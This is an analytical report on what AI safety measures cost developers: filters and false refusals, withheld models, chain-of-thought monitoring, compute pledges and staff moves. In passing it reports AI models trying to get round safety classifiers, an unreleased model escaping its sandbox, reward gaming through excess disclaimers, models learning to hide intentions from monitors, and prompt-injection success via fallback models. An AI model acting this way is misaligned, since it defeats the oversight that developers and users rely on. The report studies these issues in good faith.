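The saving does not seem to come from weaker protection. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. If it had been only as strong as the separate classifiers, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the final system is not much weaker, but only modest evidence that it is stronger.

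### Two filters and a billion requests

Suppose the hypothetical developer from the first section has 50 million customers who each send 20 legitimate requests a month. Each of these billion requests costs 1 cent in compute and brings in 2 cents of revenue.

| Monthly figures | 2025 filter | 2026 filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra compute | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Cost of extra compute | $2.37 million | $0.1 million |
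| Requests refused | 3.8 million (0.38%) | 500,000 (0.05%) |
| Customers refused at least once | 3.7 million | 500,000 |

The last row assumes that every request has the same chance of refusal. In practice refusals cluster on subjects like chemistry, so they would affect fewer people, but more often. The requests that the 2025 filter refused would have brought in only $76,000 a month, far less than the compute cost. Refusals therefore matter to the developer mainly if they drive customers away.

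Other safety measures applied at the time of use can need much more compute. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested AlignBeam, which steers the first few tokens of a specialised model's answer towards what a small, safer model would write. By default, it writes three candidate answers and another model picks the safest. The researchers put the overhead at roughly 2× in the lightest setting and 5× in the default. Doubling the compute per request would eliminate the hypothetical developer's margin.

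They also tested Llama Guard, an open filter. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 34 to 39 per cent of the harmless prompts in two test sets, compared with 10 or 11 per cent without it. These sets test for over-caution, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, where the vast majority of requests look nothing like an attack.

### False refusals in products

Anthropic has run classifiers of this kind in its products since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The 0.05 per cent refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on traffic to a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That rate does not apply to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with much broader filters.

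According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* for developers, automated checks screen every request for offensive hacking, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic tuned the checks for robustness first and warned that they would sometimes block benign technical work. Blocked requests on biology or cybersecurity could fall back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the customer would still get an answer, though probably a worse one.

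Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and dangerous research can look like ordinary medicine. Anthropic said that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months, so it accepted many false refusals in one field to avoid a delay in all the others. This is the company's own account of its motives, but the guide had given much the same reason at launch. In November 2026 Anthropic instead held back releases until its misuse classifiers improved.

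In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the biology classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Some of the remaining fallbacks are intentional, since requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. The 85 per cent figure does not separate these from mistakes, so it does not give a false-refusal rate. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

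The next version, Fable 5.1, had the same problem in cybersecurity. In its September system card, the safety document published with a model, Anthropic reported that it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's filters produced fewer false refusals than Fable 5's did at launch but were more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Checks that use less compute do not solve this problem, because the number of false refusals also depends on how cautiously the developer sets the filters.

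### Monitoring actions and reasoning

Filters guard against customers who misuse a model, but developers also monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself, especially when it works as an agent that uses tools over many steps. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that during internal use the model had occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, so a monitor has to check more than 10,000 completions, on average, for each case it finds. A cascade can lower the cost of this monitoring for the same reason that it lowers the cost of filters.

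For reasoning models, the monitor can also read the model's written reasoning steps, known as the chain of thought. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how well one model could predict properties of another's behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task. They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of true cases it caught by the share of other cases it correctly cleared. Random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors with access to the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

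Making a model easier to monitor can also increase the compute that the main model needs. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues trained a family of models with pretraining compute that varied a hundredfold, ran each one with different amounts of reasoning, and compared those that did equally well on tests of mathematics, science and coding. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model can do more of its thinking in its activations, which don't appear in the written reasoning that the monitor reads. But the smaller model needed more compute in total, and the paper calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

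OpenAI also applies the term to a small loss of ability, which is another way of measuring the same choice. Suppose a large model answers a request for 1 cent, and a smaller model needs 1.3 cents to do equally well. At equal ability, the tax is the extra 30 per cent spent on compute. If the developer spent 1.3 cents on the large model instead, the model could reason for longer and give a better answer. At equal compute, the tax is the difference in quality between that answer and the smaller model's. These prices are invented, but a 30 per cent tax would cost the hypothetical developer $3 million a month, more than the 2025 filter.

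OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, and one was noticeably off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. The comparison left out waiting time, which could matter a great deal to a customer if the smaller model has to write a much longer chain of thought.

The monitor also adds to the running cost. Guan and colleagues mostly used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the monitor, and found that monitors generally did better when they were larger or reasoned for longer. Running such a monitor on every request would be expensive. A cheaper option is to pick out suspicious cases, ask the model a follow-up question about what it did, and check its new reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that these follow-up questions also made monitoring more accurate, but they regard this result as preliminary.

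The term had a slightly different meaning in *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper from March 2025. Using a chain-of-thought monitor as part of the training reward can make a model more capable and better behaved, but too much of this training teaches it to hide its intentions while still cheating. The tax there is the improvement a developer gives up by keeping the monitor out of the reward, which is a performance loss rather than an operating cost.

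*Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) describes training that encourages a model to keep information about its eventual output in its chain of thought, without rewarding it for any particular behaviour. The training largely restored monitorability in models that had lost it, and made the behaviour of models that had not lost it easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. If the method works on the largest models without reducing their ability, developers would have less reason to replace them with smaller ones that reason for longer. They would still have to check that the training had not taught the model to hide its intentions, as the earlier method did.

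## Features held back from most customers: from DALL·E 2 to GPT-6 Astra

A filter that blocks individual requests also lets a developer offer the same model to different people on different terms. The developer can refuse a certain use to everyone, allow it only to vetted customers, or keep the whole model off the market. The best-known example of refusing a use to everyone comes from image generators in 2022, when a cautious product faced less restrictive competitors within months.

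### DALL·E 2 and its looser rivals

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022. The company had removed the most explicit images from the training data, and it banned violent, sexual and political pictures. Until September it also stopped users from uploading photographs with realistic faces, so they couldn't use it for ordinary tasks like retouching a family portrait.

Two competitors with fewer restrictions arrived that summer. Midjourney opened its service to the public in July through the chat app Discord, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a file that anyone could download. Both reached more users than DALL·E 2, though Leike called the link between fewer restrictions and more users "only correlation" in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

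DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion differed in price, openness and access. OpenAI kept a waiting list for DALL·E 2 until late September, and charged $15 for 115 prompts after a small free allowance. Stable Diffusion was free to anyone with a suitable graphics card, and programmers could build their own products on it.

The effect of Stable Diffusion's openness is especially hard to separate from the effect of its looser restrictions. It came with a filter for sexual images, but users ran the code themselves and could delete the filter. They may have chosen it to make forbidden pictures, to avoid paying or to modify the model, and download counts don't distinguish these reasons. The waiting list for DALL·E 2 complicates the comparison further, because OpenAI admitted people slowly partly to watch for misuse. Safety therefore also accounts for some of the customers it lost to the queue.

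### Claude Mythos Preview: a model the public could not buy

In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page safety document for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put the model on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the company had never done this before.

Anthropic restricted the model because it was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the programme that gave selected organisations access, reports that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, and attributes this skill to the model's general ability with code. A model that can understand and change complex software can also find its weak points, so Anthropic could not easily remove the dangerous ability and sell the rest.

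Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. After using up credits from Anthropic, they paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits, enough at those prices for 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Its actual expense was the compute for those tokens, which presumably cost less than $100 million. It also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security groups.

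General customers waited nine weeks, until Anthropic released a filtered version in June. Outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have earned from sales in those weeks. Multiplying expected demand by the list price would overstate the loss, because customers could still buy Anthropic's Opus models. The company lost only the extra they would have spent on the withheld model.

Anthropic may also have lacked the compute to serve everyone. When the filtered version, Claude Fable 5, went on sale, Anthropic included it in subscription plans for only two weeks, and said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it would restore it to those plans when it had enough capacity. If capacity was already short in April, part of the restriction cost Anthropic nothing, because it could not have met the demand anyway.

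The limits also left some defenders of computer systems without access. By June the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries. Chris Boehm, a technology executive at the security firm Zero Networks, thought this was still too few. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) quotes him as saying that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". This loss falls on other companies and their customers, so it does not count towards Anthropic's alignment tax, but it weakens the safety case for restricting a defensive tool.

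Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model, but Anthropic sold Mythos 5 only to the partners, with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Some of Fable 5's restrictions would make business sense even without a safety motive. Its filters also caught attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5 gave degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic justifies the distillation filter on safety grounds because a copy could reach the public without safeguards. But any company would want to stop competitors from copying its product, so at least part of this restriction should not count as a safety cost.

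### GPT-6 Astra: three levels of access

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so.

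Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web file.

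General customers can buy Astra but cannot use it for advanced cybersecurity work. On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers riskier get a version that refuses more. A small group of testers received the full abilities first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue was to follow for other defenders. The attack results OpenAI published for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, so ordinary customers cannot get that performance.

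OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted, and that they might interrupt work that seems unrelated to security, especially long tasks. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, which other companies use to build their software, the task stops. A false alarm is therefore probably worse for business customers, whose unattended programs fail, than for someone at a keyboard, who might lose a minute.

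OpenAI wants to sell the part of Astra it restricts. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI was offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page, so some early use will bring in no revenue.

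Partner firms let more customers benefit from restricted models without using them directly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes security firms that run the company's restricted models on a customer's behalf and agree the limits of each job in advance. The customer pays for the findings.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: one model, two levels of safeguards

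Anthropic released its next pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two days before Astra began to reach customers. The two models have identical parameters. Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 usually passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Fable 5.1 performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because the filters were triggered consistently throughout the tests.

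| Release | General customers | Vetted customers | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | None | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations, later about 200 | $25 / $125 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for the existing partners | $10 / $50 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, for life scientists first | $10 / $50 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for life scientists and security teams | $8 / $40 |

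Since June, Anthropic has charged the same base price for both versions, so it earns nothing extra per token for lifting the filters, and it has to pay for the vetting. Customers who fail or skip the vetting can still get some of the benefit through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, runs on Mythos and is available to any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

Selling one model with two levels of safeguards also gives an unusually direct measure of the performance lost to the filters. Anthropic ran both versions on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas like physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proof. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noted that none of these areas is cybersecurity and attributed the 5.1-point gap to false alarms.

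That is probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about two standard errors. In the footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic also attributed the gap to "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards", which suggests that the filters customers got interfered less. In November the two versions of the next model scored almost the same on a related set of scientific tasks, with 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Because this is a different test, it doesn't show how much the filters had improved.

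Handing a request to an older model also creates a security risk. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to take control of the agent. In one of Anthropic's tests, 64 per cent of requests went to a fallback model. Every successful attack came through that model's answers, and none came through the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1. This isn't a fair comparison of the two models, because the filters had picked out the most dangerous-looking requests for the fallback model. Even so, some of the riskiest traffic reaches a model with weaker defences.

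### What each form of withholding costs

| Form | Examples | Revenue lost | Revenue recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing a use | DALL·E 2's banned pictures; exploit writing on Fable 5.1 | Payment for the blocked requests, and customers who leave because of them | Payment for a weaker model's answer, if there is a fallback |
| Vetted access | Mythos 5.1; Astra's advanced cybersecurity work | Sales to legitimate users who are refused, never apply or are still waiting | Sales to approved customers, minus free credits; services such as Claude Security |
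| No release | Mythos Preview, for the general public; GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI reportedly shelved | All outside sales, minus what customers spend on older models | Nothing, until the developer approves some customers or releases a safer version |

These losses differ widely for the hypothetical developer from the first section, which earns a margin of 1 cent on each of a billion requests a month. If 5 per cent of the requests touch on a forbidden subject, refusing them all costs $500,000 a month in margin. If an older model answers them instead, at half the price and half the compute cost, the loss falls to $250,000, and vetting would recover part of that. Keeping the newer model off the market costs $5 million a month if every customer switches to the older model, and $10 million if they all leave.

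As with the 2025 filter, refusals cost more if they also drive customers away. If one customer in ten left because of them, the developer would lose about $1 million a month, twice the margin on the refused requests.

### Do restrictions send customers to rivals?

Nobody appears to have cleanly measured whether withholding features drove customers away from any of these products. The evidence is complaints, test rankings and developers' reactions, each of which can be explained without customers leaving.

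paddo reports complaints from two commenters on the forum Hacker News. One, who claimed to have vetted access, said Fable was still unusable for writing rules that detect intruders. The other objected that the programme lifts safeguards for a whole organisation rather than for individual users. paddo treats these as anecdotes, and people who complain about a product are often still using it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, called Fable 5's safeguards "overeager" in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He also listed its broad blocks on biology questions and Anthropic's rule of keeping customer data for 30 days as reasons against using it, but he still thought it was obviously the best model. He pointed out that customers who disliked the filters could switch to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic still sold. Anthropic would keep those customers but earn half as much per token.

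Refusals can also lower a model's ranking. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* found that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of independent tests when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but significantly lower where refusals counted as failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it refused 9 per cent and still got the highest score yet recorded. A buyer who relies on a ranking that penalises refusals might choose another model, but a lower rank alone doesn't show that the developer lost sales.

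Any customers who left may well have done so because of price rather than safety filters. The computer scientist Dawn Song, whose results appear in Mowshowitz's *AI #172*, compared models on tasks taken from real professional projects. Fable 5 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but cost around $15.70 per task, compared with $3.80. Subscribers also face limits unrelated to safety. According to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*, people on the $20 monthly plan must pay separately for every message to Fable 5.1.

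Anthropic behaves as if restrictions drive customers away. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the launch of Fable 5.1 as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Two months later, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. These changes show what the company believes about its customers, who may have cared more about price.

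Even Anthropic's private sales figures would not show whether looser filters increased sales. Fable 5.2 had looser filters, but it was also more capable, cost 20 per cent less and wrote up to 30 per cent faster, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If sales rose in November, any of these changes could be the reason.

The effect also depends on what rivals offer. In 2022, users could turn to Stable Diffusion for pictures that DALL·E 2 refused to make. In September 2026, a security researcher refused by Fable 5.1 would have found that Astra restricted the same kind of work. When the leading developers withhold the same ability, each loses fewer customers, and the first to offer it without restrictions would gain more.

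Without weakening its protection, a developer could measure how much business it loses to false alarms. When it has a more precise filter ready, it could give the filter to a random half of its customers a few months before the rest, keeping the model and price the same for both groups, and compare their spending.

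## Computing power and staff for safety: OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

AI developers usually decide in private how many chips and researchers to give to safety. OpenAI made part of that decision public in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment and pledged a share of its computing power to the problem the team would work on.

That subject was superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company had no way to control such a system, because training on human feedback only works while people can judge the answers. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within four years by building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and running it at scale on vast amounts of compute. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had divided the alignment tax into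 three kinds.

### What 20 per cent could mean

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The percentage applies to what the company had secured by July 2023, so the amount does not grow when OpenAI buys more chips. "Secured" might mean only chips already running, or it might include capacity on order. According to a source in Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team also never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year.

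Some readers thought the pledge was larger than it was. A South China Morning Post headline described the mission as using a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, without mentioning a cut-off date.

Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of compute a year, and its total supply then doubled annually, reaching 800 units in the fourth year. The company would have 1,500 units over the four years.

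| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 supply, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5 per cent of the July 2023 supply, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

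The most generous reading gives safety 15 times as much compute as the least generous. The first reading is the only one in which safety's compute grows as fast as the company's. Under the second, safety's share falls from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

Annual doubling may be a cautious assumption. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before going public. If Anthropic had promised safety a fifth of its bill for the first half of 2025, it would have owed about $466 million every half-year, or about 5 per cent of its bill a year later.

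### Refused requests and the end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. The company then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people, and gave the remaining members other work.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received the promised compute. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but the sources said managers routinely turned the team down. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held up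 its more ambitious ideas.

These sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. After resigning, Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His posts support the claim of a shortage, but he didn't say in them how much of the 20 per cent his team received.

Five sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman and staff pressure brought him back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sources also told Kahn that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If so, the team's compute depended more on his standing in the company than on the published promise.

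Whether OpenAI broke that promise depends on how the pledge is read. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023. If the pledge meant a fifth of that supply every year, OpenAI clearly fell short. If it meant 5 per cent a year, the team should have received about 4 of the 100 units by May 2024, and the sources' statement doesn't show whether it did. If OpenAI had intended to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have refused nearly every request and still been on schedule. Even disbanding the team did not strictly end the pledge, because OpenAI had promised the compute for work on the problem, to which it expected many teams to contribute.

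The refusals are therefore the strongest evidence against the company, more so than the shortfall from 20 per cent. OpenAI had said its plan would use "vast amounts of compute", but on these accounts it denied chips to the researchers working on that plan when they were using far less than the promised share.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on more powerful future ones. That preference is reasonable, but OpenAI had promised to fund a different kind of research, and the parts of the reply that Kahn quotes do not address the promised compute.

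### Spending figures since 2025

Anthropic's S-1 shows much more about a developer's compute than OpenAI's pledge did, though the breakdown by Tom's Hardware has no line for safety. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, which include both alignment experiments and work to make Claude more capable.

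A developer making a new pledge would need to specify which of these totals it meant. A fifth of the whole bill would be $1.8 billion for the half-year, but a fifth of the research and training portion would be $1.2 billion. Anthropic manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that compute.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August 2026, when it also paused some frontier training because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software). After the escape, OpenAI cut the number of connections that a model in training might use to reach the internet, but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. As part of the extra safety work, it then used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its training environments. Business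 Standard reported in October that this search took a vast amount of computing power, and that the agents found flaws in almost all the remaining services, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI installed patches, tightened the network and told the suppliers.

"Vast" could mean anything from a thousandth to a tenth of OpenAI's compute. The results at least show that the spending was useful, since a model in training could have exploited the same flaws.

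### Anthropic moves its engineers

Anthropic has disclosed more about the staff it assigns to safety than about the computing power. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, while product teams stopped developing most new features. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the reassignments as temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

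The effort began before Anthropic disclosed, in July, that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The company says it started the effort because Claude Mythos Preview was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers and because its own use of AI agents had outgrown its older monitoring methods.

As with Fable 5's distillation filter, only part of this counts as an alignment tax, because Anthropic also has commercial reasons to want reliability, privacy and protection from theft. The same is true of the other work Anthropic did that spring. For about a month it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults. Some rewarded cheating, which is a safety problem, but others were broken, and fixing those probably made training more productive.

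An earlier decision was closer to a pure safety cost. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, for example by adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the problem began, changed the training environments and trained again, so it paid for those three days of compute twice.

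The second round of reassignments came in the autumn. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on release of its next AI model* that they will stay there indefinitely. In late November the company said it was moving more than 100 others, as it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the later group includes some of its senior technical team leaders.

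Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months, which implies at least 5,000 staff by the autumn. The 150 engineers were therefore between 3 and 6.5 per cent of the company, and the 100 who moved in November were about 2 per cent.

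These are shares of people who changed jobs. To calculate the share of staff working on safety, an outsider would also need to know how many people already worked there and which of them count as safety staff. An engineer who repairs a faulty training environment could be counted as either safety or model-building staff. Companies could raise their safety headcount substantially by changing the rule for who counts.

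Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz mostly accepts that specific choices, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biology questions aggressively, were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. He also relays a list by Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft bill, that includes massive internal use of compute to speed up AI research. A company can move 100 people to safety and still increase its spending on capabilities by far more.

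Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing to investors as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the filing and the essay differ because they address different audiences, and neither is a neutral record of how much the company gives up.

### What the chips and people would otherwise have produced

When chips and skilled staff are scarce, safety work costs a developer more than wages and electricity. The developer also gives up what those chips and staff would have produced on other work, which economists call the opportunity cost.

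Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what it costs to use chips for safety research. In the first half of 2026 the company earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. About $5.50 of that remained after partner fees and marketing. Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so it could presumably have sold more at the same prices. On those numbers, moving $1 million worth of chip time from customers to alignment experiments would cost the company about $5.5 million.

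That estimate applies only to chips that would otherwise have served paying customers. Anthropic loses little immediate revenue if it takes the chips from free accounts instead. Taking them from training makes its next model weaker or later, and that loss is much harder to estimate in dollars.

The cost of computing power for safety also depends on when a developer orders it. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. A developer that plans its safety research that far ahead can order extra chips and pay roughly the market price. If a safety team asks for more chips in the middle of a quarter, the developer has to take them from another team. This may help explain why OpenAI's managers refused the flex requests, but it also means they could have avoided much of the conflict by reserving capacity when they made the pledge.

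The cost of reassigning staff is harder to estimate. At $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee, moving 150 engineers for three months corresponds to about $250 million. If they each earned $500,000 a year (an invented figure), their pay for those three months would be about $19 million. The $250 million figure is probably too high, because most of Anthropic's revenue that spring came from existing models, which customers would have kept paying for while new features waited. Moving senior researchers off the next model could cost more than the average per employee, because a few of them can affect how good the model is and when it arrives. That loss would not show up for months.

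### Can AI do the safety work more cheaply?

OpenAI's 2023 plan depended on replacing scarce researchers with compute. By 2026, companies were doing this for some kinds of safety work. OpenAI's agents searched its training environments for flaws, and Anthropic used its models to probe its own sandboxes. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Claude is helping to write replacements for outside software the company no longer wants to depend on. Amodei said the number of flaws was typical of what AI was finding across the industry.

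This approach suits the search for flaws, because a person or program can usually check whether an attack works. Alignment research often lacks such a test. OpenAI's plan required the company to align the automated researcher before relying on it, so people had to do some expensive work first.

AI also creates more work that needs checking. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These are Anthropic's own figures, and more code does not necessarily mean more useful work, but people still have to review the code or trust a model to do so.

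Anthropic had this problem with its training environments. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than its automated checks could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the checks flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, so bad environments stayed in training longer.

Even if AI makes each check faster, a company may need more reviewers. Suppose a person takes five hours to check an environment, four to look for faults and one to judge whether a suspected fault is real. If AI takes over the search, each reviewer can check five times as many environments. But if AI also helps other staff produce ten times as many, the company needs twice as many reviewers as before.

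AI reviewers could also take over the judging, but this would use more compute and increase the risk that the reviewers miss the same faults as the models they check. Customers are already waiting for chips, so using compute for review would leave less for them.

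## Time for testing before release: OpenAI from GPT-4 to o3

Adding reviewers doesn't always speed up a release, because some checks can't start until others finish. OpenAI's releases since 2023 give the best public record of how much calendar time a developer allows for those checks.

### Which checks set the calendar

OpenAI tests its major models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Much of this testing runs automatically. OpenAI's system card for o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, reports that the model made 16 attempts at each of more than 100 hacking puzzles and tried to break into a simulated online shop 30 times under each of three conditions. The company also tested a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

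People do the rest of the work. Red-teamers try to get round the safeguards or provoke harmful answers. Outside organisations run their own tests. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how well models work unaided, and Apollo Research looks for deception. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders accept or reject. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability cannot go on sale until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. After a worrying result, staff therefore strengthen a safeguard, red-teamers attack it again, and someone reruns the tests on the changed model.

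Internal and outside testers can work at the same time, and staff can write tests and book experts before the model is ready. But testers can't evaluate the final version or attack its safeguards until those have been built.

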